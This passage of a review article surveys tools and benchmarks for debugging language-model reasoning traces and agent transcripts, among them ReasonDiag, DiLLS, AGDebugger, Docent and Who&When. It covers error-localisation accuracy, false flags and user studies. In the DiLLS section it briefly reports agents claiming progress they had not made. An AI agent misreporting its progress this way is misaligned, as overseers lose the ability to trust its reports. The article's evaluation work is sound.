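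Other estimates vary just as much with the definition. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers from three small models, but this figure depends on the cut-off for an automatic score. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models reviewed Nemotron 3 Super's correct solutions to AIME 2026 problems and found an average of 0.99 defects per solution, of which it rated only 0.17 as fatal.

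Software can check the steps exactly if researchers design the problems to allow it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems for which they knew every quantity and dependency. Traces were nearly always valid on familiar problems, but on the hardest ones, 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formatting error and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. These models are tiny, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. But the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and it again shows why checking the arithmetic is not enough.

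In medicine, *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained on clinical guidelines. The model recommended the right action in 68.3% of 300 cases, but two AI judges accepted its written reasoning in only 58.9% and 60.1% of them. About one in eight correct recommendations lacked an adequate explanation. Some of those explanations may have been incomplete rather than wrong, and an AI model also supplied the answer key.

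A checker that looks only at final answers can score well and still miss every such case. On the physics solutions, it would catch all 83 with wrong answers, raise no false alarms, and miss all 24 that have a correct answer but a false step. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed, would be 0.888. Yeadon and colleagues also gave eight AI monitors the correct answers and asked them to check the reasoning. The monitors then caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but did no better on the 24 with correct answers and a false step.

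Many wrong steps do not harm the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no link to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. A developer with limited time should therefore start with the wrong steps that feed into an answer. But the blood-test mistake, which is harmless when the question is about acidosis, leads to a wrong answer when the question is about all of the patient's disorders. Traces with correct answers can therefore contain more examples of a fault that causes errors elsewhere.

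### Missing data or missing design

Xiang and colleagues, who built VeriLLMed, argue that earlier tools, including Errudite and Seq2Seq-Vis, give too little support for finding medically meaningful faults in reasoning and deciding how to fix them. They describe LIT as organised mainly around generated text and local behaviour rather than a multi-step process. The blood-test case supports their argument about the tools as released.

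The best reply is that developers can extend these tools. In Errudite, Wu and colleagues combine simple extractors into more complex ones, and a developer could write a new extractor that returns the first wrong step. Tenney and colleagues write of LIT that "New types can be easily defined", and developers can add components to display them. Suppose that somebody had labelled every step of every trace. The row for step 3 might look like this:

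| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `text` | A delta ratio of 1.33 indicates an added metabolic alkalosis. |
| `verdict` | Wrong |
| `reason` | The threshold for an added alkalosis is 2 |
| `premises` | Step 2 |
| `rule` | Reading the delta ratio |

A user could then use LIT's ordinary table to find the first wrong step in each trace and every other trace that breaks the same rule, including those with correct answers. A developer might also adapt LIT's graph display for structured predictions to draw the links between steps.

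Most of the gap therefore seems to come from missing data. A non-specialist could find the fault in step 3 from a plain spreadsheet with these labels, but would have to guess without them, however good the display. Such labels are expensive but feasible to collect. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), 86 physicians reviewed medical reasoning and machine-proposed errors. On a shared set of 5,763 steps, two independent physicians agreed on 84.71% of the labels.

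The remaining limits come from the tools' design. A graph of 455 segments is unreadable unless the software can hide most of it. Storing each step as a row breaks up the trace, and any average over rows gives long traces more weight. When a person changes the verdict on step 3, the display should also flag step 4 for review. A developer could handle all of this in LIT, but at some point the work would amount to building a new tool.

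VeriLLMed combines a source of medical knowledge with new displays, so its usefulness alone can't show which of the two contributes more to it. A fair test would be to load the same step labels into LIT and VeriLLMed and compare how many faults developers correctly explain with each.

The table below describes how each tool would work if a developer had adapted it to a model with downloadable weights. The last column gives the effect of adding step labels like those above.

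| Test | Seq2Seq-Vis | Errudite | LIT | With labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the first wrong step | No | No | No | Yes, by filtering |
| Say why it is wrong | Only if similar training text happens to contain the rule | Partly, through edits by someone who knows the rule | Partly, through the same edits | Yes, if the labels include reasons |
| Trace what depends on it | No, since attention is a poor guide to these links | No | No, since salience doesn't record premises | Yes, but long traces need a new display |
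| Find the same fault elsewhere | No | Partly, where the wording is similar | Partly, by text search or similar vectors | Yes, if the labels name the rule |
| Check that the step affected the answer | Yes, by forcing different words | Partly, if the trace is part of the input | Yes, by editing the trace and letting the model continue | No change, since this requires running the model |

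## Checking and displaying a single reasoning trace

With labelled steps, a developer could find the wrong threshold in the blood-test trace by filtering a table, but physicians can't label every trace a model writes. ReasonDiag, the system by Chen and colleagues, automatically generates similar labels for one trace at a time and displays them alongside the text so that a person can check them.

Chen and colleagues first asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to look for errors in an example trace. One user began with the plan, another with the key assumptions, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. Several couldn't connect conclusions to their premises, and some searched the web to check facts. ReasonDiag automates these searches and draws the connections between premises and conclusions.

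### From raw text to suspect steps

The paper's main example is the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Hubble launched in 1990, so the answer is 35. In the table below, steps 2 and 3 come from the paper, and steps 1 and 4 were added for illustration.

| Step | Text | Function | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let us take this one step at a time. | Planning | None | Nothing to check |
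| 2 | The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992. | Recalling a fact | None | False |
| 3 | So we compute 2025 − 1992. | Calculating | The question, step 2 | Follows, but from a false premise |
| 4 | The answer is 33 years. | Final answer | Step 3 | Follows, but from a false premise |

ReasonDiag produces this kind of record in six stages.

1. Split. Each sentence becomes a step.
2. Label. GPT-5 assigns each step one or more of eight functions, such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt. The categories come from *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps matter to a model's answer.
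3. Filter. GPT-5 sets aside steps that make no checkable claim, such as "This seems reasonable".
4. Link. For each remaining step, GPT-5 reads the question and the trace so far and lists the earlier steps that the new one relies on.
5. Check facts. Loki, an open-source fact-checking program, turns a step into web searches and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence.
6. Check logic. GPT-5 translates a step and its premises into formulas, which a program called Z3 then tests.

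Mistakes in earlier stages carry over to later ones. For example, if GPT-5 misses a premise, a sound step can look unsupported. Chen and colleagues chose their linking method because an earlier study had reported that it found 90% of premises. Linking may be harder in long, untidy traces like those in Lee and colleagues' study, where even the best model's links often differed from the human ones.

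The fact check could help with specialist claims. For instance, a web search might well have found the correct threshold for the delta ratio. But ReasonDiag also flags a step as a factual error when the search finds nothing or the sources conflict, so it could wrongly flag many true statements in a specialist field.

### The test a solver should run

Z3 takes a list of conditions and determines whether any set of values satisfies all of them. The standard way to test whether a conclusion follows is to give the solver the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If these have no solution, the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false:

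P₁, …, Pₙ entail C exactly when P₁, …, Pₙ and "not C" have no solution together.

Let L be the launch year and T the number of years from L to 2025. The table shows three sets of premises for the conclusion T = 33.

| Premises | Together with T = 33 | Together with T ≠ 33 | Does T = 33 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1992 and T = 2025 − L | Has a solution | No solution | Yes |
| L = 1992 | Has a solution | Has a solution | No, because nothing connects T to L |
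| L = 1990 and T = 2025 − L | No solution | Has a solution | No, because the premises contradict it |

Chen and colleagues describe a different check, in which their program "encodes the conclusion as a logical formula and the premises as constraints" and tests whether these are satisfiable. They do not mention negating the conclusion. Their check corresponds to the second column, which shows only whether the premises and the conclusion are consistent. It would catch the contradiction in the last row but miss the unsupported conclusion in the middle row.

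They also write that any small leap or unstated assumption makes the result unsatisfiable. That isn't true of either test, since the middle row has a solution in both columns. The description may be imprecise. The published prompts tell GPT-5 to omit the call to Z3, so they don't show which test the software runs.

Writers usually leave obvious assumptions unstated, so the entailment test would flag someone who never wrote down that T = 2025 − L. A consistency test would flag fewer such omissions but miss many real gaps in an argument. Both tests depend on GPT-5's translation, because Z3 gives an exact answer even if the formula is wrong.

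### Following a missed borrow through 97 steps

ReasonDiag shows the results in two linked diagrams next to the original text. The first, an arc diagram, places the steps along a horizontal line and marks the wrong ones in red. Red arcs above the line run from each wrong step to the later steps it affects. Grey arcs below the line run backward from expressions of doubt to the steps they concern.

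The second diagram, the section view, groups the steps under short summaries and connects premises to conclusions. A green circle with a red outline marks a step, such as step 3 in the Hubble example, that seems correct in itself but depends on an earlier error. Clicking a wrong step opens the web evidence against it or, if the error is in the logic, the step's premises.

In one case study, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI examined a 97-step trace of a calculation. She filtered the arc diagram to show only the final answer, which had a red outline. When she clicked on it, the section view highlighted the steps that led to it, and she followed the red path back to the first error. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but had not reduced the thousands digit. In 5,200 − 1,700, the same mistake would give 4,500 instead of 3,500.

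The student also noticed flagged steps that had no long red arcs but were followed by expressions of doubt. The missed borrow had led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and each time the model adjusted earlier digits. Chen and colleagues call several of these corrections successful, although the final answer still depended on an error.

This case covers three of the five tests of reasoning-level debugging: the student located the error, explained it and saw what depended on it. She didn't test whether correcting the borrow would have changed the answer, and ReasonDiag has no function for that. The red path shows that later steps cite earlier ones as premises, but it doesn't prove that the error caused the wrong answer.

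In a second case, the diagrams helped a doctoral student in machine learning find an omission. The model had been asked how many times the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The student filtered for steps with many connections and found a section on possible players that never fed into the answer. The model had gathered facts about one of them, Roy White, then dropped him without making the comparison. The student also saw that the model first qualified a figure with "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established a few steps later without new evidence.

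### How many flags are right

Chen and colleagues tested the automatic checks on 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with known errors. Annotators from a pool of ten labelled the 1,171 checkable sentences, and an author settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers compared the checks with two simpler methods, both using GPT-5. One prompted it for a yes-or-no judgement on each sentence, and the other used DeltaBench's own prompt, adapted to judge sentences instead of whole sections.

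| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5 with the adapted DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the method flags. ReasonDiag finds more errors than the yes-or-no prompt, but about seven in ten of the steps it flags are correct.

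At these average rates, in a trace with ten wrong steps, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 steps, including eight of the wrong ones. GPT-5 with the yes-or-no prompt would flag about 15, including six or seven of the wrong ones. A person using ReasonDiag would therefore check about 11 more steps to find one or two more errors.

The F1 scores in the table can't be calculated from the precision and recall columns, because Chen and colleagues computed all three scores for each trace and then averaged them, as they explain in the paper's appendix. Applying the F1 formula, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), to the two columns would give ReasonDiag 0.443 instead of 0.386. Computing F1 for each trace from the appendix's figures and then averaging does give about 0.386.

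This average gives a trace with 28 checkable sentences as much weight as one with 154, but ReasonDiag does much worse on long traces. Its precision averages 0.43 on the eight traces with fewer than 100 checkable sentences and 0.11 on the other five, where about nine in ten flags are false on average. The yes-or-no prompt also does worse on long traces, but its precision falls only from 0.50 to 0.32. People most need help with long traces, so this weakness is more serious than the overall average suggests.

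The advantage in recall is also uncertain. ReasonDiag found a larger share of the errors than the other method in seven traces, a smaller share in three, and the same share in three. With only 13 traces, this difference could be due to chance.

When ReasonDiag wrongly flags a step, it often also flags the steps that depend on it, and this propagation accounts for 44.48% of the false positives. One trace contained the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (3 + 4 = 10 − 3, for example). The fact checker found a related but different claim on the web and treated it as a refutation. That mistake led to a run of 18 flagged steps, and the same trace had another run of 98.

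Chen and colleagues argue that flagging too much is better than flagging too little, because a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace. They add that a user can trace a run of flags back to its source and check that step first. The propagated errors therefore take less effort to check than their number suggests. But more than half of the false positives have other causes, and a user has to check those separately. A person who doesn't know the subject may also be unable to tell that the original flag was wrong.

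### Sixteen people's ratings

Chen and colleagues then had 16 people from a university use ReasonDiag on the two cases described above. The participants came from fields such as finance, engineering and biochemistry, and most used reasoning models nearly every day. They rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, 6.06 for diagnosing errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct. They rated the display of how errors spread lower, at 5.44, and one participant said that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

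With the web evidence, participants could explain factual errors immediately. Subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. The software showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out why the step was wrong.

Nobody in the ReasonDiag study did the same tasks with plain text, so the study can't support the paper's conclusion that the tool helps people more than reading plain text does. The study also reports how people rated their experience, but not how often they found the right step.

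### Other ways to display a trace

Several other systems organise reasoning without checking it, and each adds something different.

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) displays alternative lines of reasoning side by side. The user picks one of six reasoning methods, such as having the model explore several approaches and score each, and ReasonGraph shows the result as a flowchart with the chosen path highlighted. The model has to mark its reasoning with special tags so that software can easily divide the text, which means the method doesn't work for traces already written without them. Li and colleagues report that parsing is almost always accurate when the model follows the format, and that about 90% of users managed without help. They claim that ReasonGraph improves error detection, but they didn't test this.

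Hippo, a tool presented in *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets people change a model's reasoning. It turns a trace from DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics that the user can edit, delete or extend. When the reasoning relies on an assumption about the user, such as their travel budget, Hippo pauses and prompts the user about it. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. A developer could use Hippo to run the test that ReasonDiag leaves out, which is to correct one step and compare the new answer with the old one.

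*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows the strategy a model follows in its reasoning trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided DeepSeek-R1's traces into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. One layout shows the phases as large blocks that open to show summaries and then the original text. The other places them on a timeline, where longer phases take up more space.

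iGraph, by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, represents each quantity in a mathematics problem as a node and each operation as a link. It reveals the solution one step at a time and gives each quantity the same colour throughout.

Like ReasonDiag, *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a display with automatic checks. It separates a trace's overall strategy from its detailed execution and uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running tools, to look for errors. It also combines results into a profile of each model's typical faults, which ReasonDiag does not produce.

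### Effects on comprehension

The best evidence on comprehension comes from ReTrace. Felder and colleagues gave 18 people three traces each, one as raw text and one in each of the two layouts. The traces answered a school mathematics question, a logic puzzle and a question about a passage on medieval history.

| Measure (median unless stated) | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's summary, out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
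| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Ease of the task, out of 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| People who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The only significant comprehension difference Felder and colleagues report is that people estimated the percentage of checking more accurately with the blocks. This is a weak test of understanding, because both layouts display the percentage and people only had to read it. The better summaries are more interesting, since writing one requires a grasp of the whole trace, but the difference is small. People also found the task significantly easier with the timeline and reported significantly less effort with the blocks. They were not significantly faster with either layout.

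The displays did show people repetition they had missed in the raw text. For the history question, DeepSeek-R1 only had to subtract 1410 from 1422, but 88.3% of the steps in its trace were checking and refinement. Several participants were surprised at how often the model repeated itself, and one pointed out that it had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase.

Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with an editable text version of the same reasoning. Sixteen people used both to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents mismanage their money. On a seven-point scale, they rated Hippo higher for making sense of the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19) and for awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). These ratings are people's impressions of their own understanding, which may be wrong. After using Hippo, seven people felt more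 cautious about the final answer and seven felt less cautious. One of those who felt less cautious trusted the answer because it would reflect their own feedback, which is a poor reason to trust a factual claim.

Studies from the second half of 2026 had similar results. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested traces with cross-references between steps and a way to comment on each step, and people rated them more useful and easier to use than ordinary traces. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about AI agents' work 38% faster with the new display than with an existing one. Structured displays therefore probably make long traces less tiring to read and information quicker to look up, but there is less evidence that they help people understand the reasoning better.

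### Effects on finding errors

A person can follow a trace well and still miss a mistake in it. Participants in the ReTrace study judged answers no more accurately with either layout than with raw text. But the questions were easy and nearly everyone was right with raw text, so neither layout could have improved accuracy much.

The iGraph study is a better test. Zhou and colleagues showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems with planted errors. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text, a version that looked like computer code, or the graph. Students had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the wrong step.

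| Format | Solutions judged accurately | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants did significantly better at both tasks with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, but they were not significantly faster with any of them. The first column is less convincing than the second, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would score 90%, more than any group's average. For the second column, participants had to pick out the wrong step from four to seven, which they couldn't do reliably by assuming that every solution was wrong.

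The graph had the highest scores, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. They all colour the quantities and put a summary of the problem next to the solution. Those features may explain most of the benefit, and they are much easier to build than a graph. The paper also reports the same overall test result for judging solutions, identifying steps and time. At least two of these are probably copying errors, though the separate comparisons with plain text do differ.

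Zhou and colleagues suggest that their best designs could also help with medical diagnosis, but this is doubtful without further tests. The students could easily have solved these problems themselves, so they only needed help keeping track of the numbers. A graph of the blood-test trace would clearly connect 1.33 to "metabolic alkalosis", but a reader who didn't know the threshold would still see nothing wrong. The solutions were also far shorter than a typical trace from a reasoning model. The choice of planted errors can also affect the outcome. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which plants errors in GPT-5's traces, warns that people's checking may depend on the type of error and where it occurs.

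Results for AI agents are mixed. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) asked 20 people what coding agents had done, where they had gone wrong and why. Participants answered faster and more accurately with its display than with the agents' ordinary logs. But according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an interface meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. High ratings like those for ReasonDiag could hide the same problem.

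None of this shows whether automatic flags help when most of them are false. The students in the iGraph study had no flags, and the participants in the ReasonDiag study had nothing to compare the flags with. False flags might waste people's time, lead them to ignore flags, or persuade them that a sound step is wrong. An experiment could test this by presenting the same long traces in ReasonDiag's display with flags, in the same display without flags, and as plain text, then counting the errors people find and the sound steps they reject.

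### Many traces on one map

Even a good display of a single trace takes time to read, and a developer may have thousands. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculate that reading 100 traces at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Their tool instead plots many traces on one map, which shows how close the model was to each possible answer as it reasoned.

The tool works only with multiple-choice questions. After each step, it asks how probable the model finds each option and converts this into a distance:

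distance = P(option | question and steps so far)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the option. For one-token options, a probability of 50% gives a distance of 2, and 5% gives a distance of 20. The tool rescales the distances to add up to 1, then arranges the steps in two dimensions, with steps that have similar distances close together.

On 50 algebra problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually settled on wrong answers earlier than on right ones. With one method of reasoning, incorrect traces were close to a wrong answer after 20–40% of the steps, while correct traces reached the right answer only in the last fifth. Settling early could therefore be a useful warning sign, although the sample is small.

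The same distances can also help choose an answer. A simple classifier was trained on them to predict whether a trace is correct, and its scores were used to weight a vote across several traces. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the weighted vote raised accuracy to over 65% with up to 50 traces per question, while an unweighted vote stayed at around 30%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so part of the gain reflects an unusually poor starting point.

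The map needs the model's probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. It also leaves out the content of the steps. A developer can see that a group of traces moved toward the wrong option at about the same stage, but has to read some of the traces to find out whether they share a fault.

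## Finding recurring failures across many agent transcripts

An agent may search websites, run code and edit files over hundreds of steps, so a map of answer options can't describe its work. Its transcript, the full record of one run, contains the model's text and the output of the tools it used. Some systems divide the work among several agents, which send each other instructions and results.

The fault may be in an action, a tool's reply or a message between agents, and it may occur long before the run ends. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a separate error in the budget but left the hotel total unchanged. The paper's 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps, and half continue for at least 48 steps after the step that annotators blamed.

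Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs, so the end of a transcript is often a poor place to look for the error. Wrong steps also cluster. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% after a wrong step. Some of this difference may be due to hard tasks producing more errors throughout, but counting wrong steps would still overstate the number of separate faults.

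A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. An evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts, so developers need ways to understand one run quickly, test what caused its failure, and find how many other runs failed the same way.

### Layered summaries of a run (DiLLS)

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, interviewed eight developers, who said they needed an overview of what the agents had planned and done before they could make sense of the log. DiLLS provides one for centralised systems, in which an agent called the orchestrator makes a plan and assigns work to the others. Its input is the log of one run, together with the agents' answers to extra questions about their plans and progress. A language model summarises this material in three layers:

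- The activity is the whole attempt to complete the task. A table lists each plan and marks its actions as completed, failed or not started. Between two plans, the user can see why the system gave up on the first.
- An action is one part of a plan, such as reading an article. Clicking on it opens a list of what each agent did and whether it worked.
- An operation is a single move, such as opening a web page. This layer shows the original log.

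Twelve developers each had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose another with a plain chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. They were also more confident in their findings with DiLLS (4.50 out of 5, against 3.42). DiLLS particularly helped them notice bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a long log.

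The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody had a correct list of failures, so some of the additional ones may not be real. Three people examined each run under each condition. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures were reported by all three, compared with 20% with the log. The higher agreement could mean that their findings were more accurate, but people who read the same summary may also repeat its mistakes. In one run, the agents reported progress when they had only found the same article again under a new plan. The participant caught this by checking the details, which a hurried user might not do.

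### Returning to an earlier message (AGDebugger)

DiLLS can suggest a cause but can't test it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to an earlier point in a run, edit a message and have the agents continue from there. This resembles forcing a word in Seq2Seq-Vis, except that AGDebugger must also restore the agents' state, such as which web page the browsing agent has open. It saves this state before the agents process each message. The display shows each attempt as a column of coloured blocks, one per message, so the user can see where the attempts diverge.

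One test case, also used in the ReasonDiag study, was the question about the 1977 Yankee with the most walks. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer. Participants found that the orchestrator had requested the player's statistics without instructing the browsing agent to sort the table by walks. A developer could add that instruction and see whether the answer changed.

Eight people spent 30 minutes trying to correct either this run or one about presidents' birthplaces. They already had a list of errors that six earlier participants had found. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, and rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. Only two of the eight got the agents to produce the right answer.

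Even a successful edit may not identify the cause. One of the two successful participants told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, which avoided the original fault without showing what it was. The other simplified the plan and told the agents to sort a table first, which is better evidence that the original instructions caused the failure.

An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by chance, without any edit. If an unchanged rerun works one time in five, someone who tries five useless edits has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). Luck is a less likely explanation in this study, since the agents had consistently failed both tasks, but in general a developer should rerun the edited and unedited versions several times each. Some actions also can't be undone. AGDebugger can return an agent to the moment before it sent an email, but the recipient will still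 have the email.

### Searching and clustering transcripts (Docent)

DiLLS and AGDebugger each examine one run at a time, but Docent searches a whole collection. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented it for the research organisation Transluce in *Introducing Docent*. The user supplies the transcripts and a question in ordinary language. Docent turns the question into a rubric, a precise description of what counts as a match, and prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous.

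A language model then applies the rubric to each transcript separately, and a second step groups the results. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the first step looks for agents that tried to open nonexistent files, and the second groups these cases by cause. Users can click on a match to see where it occurs and why the model selected it, and charts show how common the behaviour is. The rubric serves much the same purpose as an Errudite query, but a model judges which cases belong to the group.

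Transluce's *Search and clustering* advises against using Docent's original search page as the main workflow and recommends having a coding agent write a longer analysis plan. Such a plan can keep dividing clusters until each is "specific enough to act on", as Transluce's *Docent Agent* puts it.

That goal may be hard to reach reliably. Meng and colleagues emphasise that Docent takes only minutes, but this doesn't show that its results are accurate. Rahman and colleagues had two Gemini models sort the same agent mistakes. The models' agreement beyond chance was 0.66 out of 1 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for 88 specific categories. This is indirect evidence about Docent, which may use other models and instructions, but it suggests that the most useful clusters could also be the least reliable.

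Transluce's walkthrough also begins by selecting the failed runs. As with an Errudite query, the developer should then apply the rubric to the successful runs as well, to see whether the behaviour is less common there.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

Other methods try to find the cause of each failure automatically. They usually start from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. The labels are therefore informed judgements about what a correction would have changed.

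Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the error in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the error, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its average accuracy of 14.2% was barely better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing.

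Newer models do better on the same benchmark, but longer runs are still difficult.

| Test | Model | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 (five methods) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 30.4–36.4% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software engineering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 26.8% |
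| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | GPT-5.5 | – | 32.3% |

The LongRCA rows show results for Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method, which retrieves suspicious steps and then checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction. The best existing method found the exact step in 13.2% of the 1,140 runs. The agent scores are less impressive than they look, because always naming the role most often at fault in each of the benchmark's five sources would be right 40.3% of the time. Rahman and colleagues asked for the first mistake, whether or not it was decisive, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

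People also disagree about where a run went wrong. Two of Zhang, Feng and colleagues' annotators, reading the same run independently, chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and the same role in 66.1%. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a model that scores 30% against the final labels is closer to an individual annotator than that score suggests. Some misses are small. In the failed software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. Its answer is therefore a reasonable place to start reading, though it is often wrong.

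Accuracy figures also depend on which step a benchmark counts as the decisive error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. In these runs the agent left something undone, and the benchmark placed the error at the step where it gave up. GPT-4o did worse because it tended to choose an earlier cause, which may be what a developer wants to know. Explaining the benchmark's definition to GPT-4o raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another.

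Planted errors can make a method look much better than it is. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the wording of each step. The classifier found the exact step of the error in 90.86% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.06% of one set of runs with natural errors. The natural runs were also longer, at about 27 steps each compared with six, and there were far fewer of them to train on, so planting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, accuracy on real failures is likely to be closer to 27% than to 91%.

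Labels that are unreliable for individual runs can still be useful in aggregate. For one system in Who&When, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for failures. But errors don't always cancel out, because a labeller that tends to wrongly attribute failures to the browsing agent will overcount that agent's failures however many transcripts it labels.

### Estimating how common a failure is

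Suppose a language model looks for one fault in 1,000 transcripts and flags 100. The true rate is 10% only if the false flags happen to equal the missed cases. If the model's precision is 80%, then 80 of the 100 flags are right. If its recall is 50%, those 80 are half of all the cases, so the true number is 160:

true cases = flagged cases × precision / recall = 100 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 160

| | Has the fault | Does not | Total |
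|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 820 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

At the same precision, the true number would be 100 if recall were 80% and 200 if recall were 40%. We can't tell which is correct from the 100 flags alone.

Precision and recall figures from a published benchmark are a poor substitute for checking, because precision depends on how common the fault is. When Rahman and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which software engineering runs contained an error, its precision was 60.9% and its recall 82.0%. About half of those runs contained an error, so it must also have flagged about 55% of the correct runs. If only 100 of 1,000 runs contained an error, the same rates would produce 82 correct flags and about 493 false ones, reducing precision to 14%.

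The developer therefore needs to check a sample from that collection. Checking only the flagged transcripts gives the precision but can't reveal missed cases. In the invented example, the developer could read all 100 flagged transcripts and a random 180 of the other 900. If 80 of the first group and 16 of the second have the fault, the estimated total is 80 + 900 × 16/180 = 160. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be between about 130 and 200. Reading more unflagged transcripts would narrow that range.

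Comparing two versions of an agent requires a separate sample from each. If the new version has 70 flags instead of 100, the fault may have become rarer, or the labeller may be missing more cases because the new version describes its actions differently. The people who check the samples should not know which version produced a transcript, and two of them should read some of the same transcripts to see how often they disagree.

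## Checking reasoning against a knowledge graph

Checking a sample of transcripts requires knowledge of the subject, and most developers don't know medicine. A knowledge graph can supply some of this knowledge. It is a database of concepts joined by typed relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, so software can look up whether two concepts in a model's reasoning are connected. Physicians could judge the same steps directly, but software can check each new trace against the graph with little extra effort.

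### Everyday questions and ConceptNet

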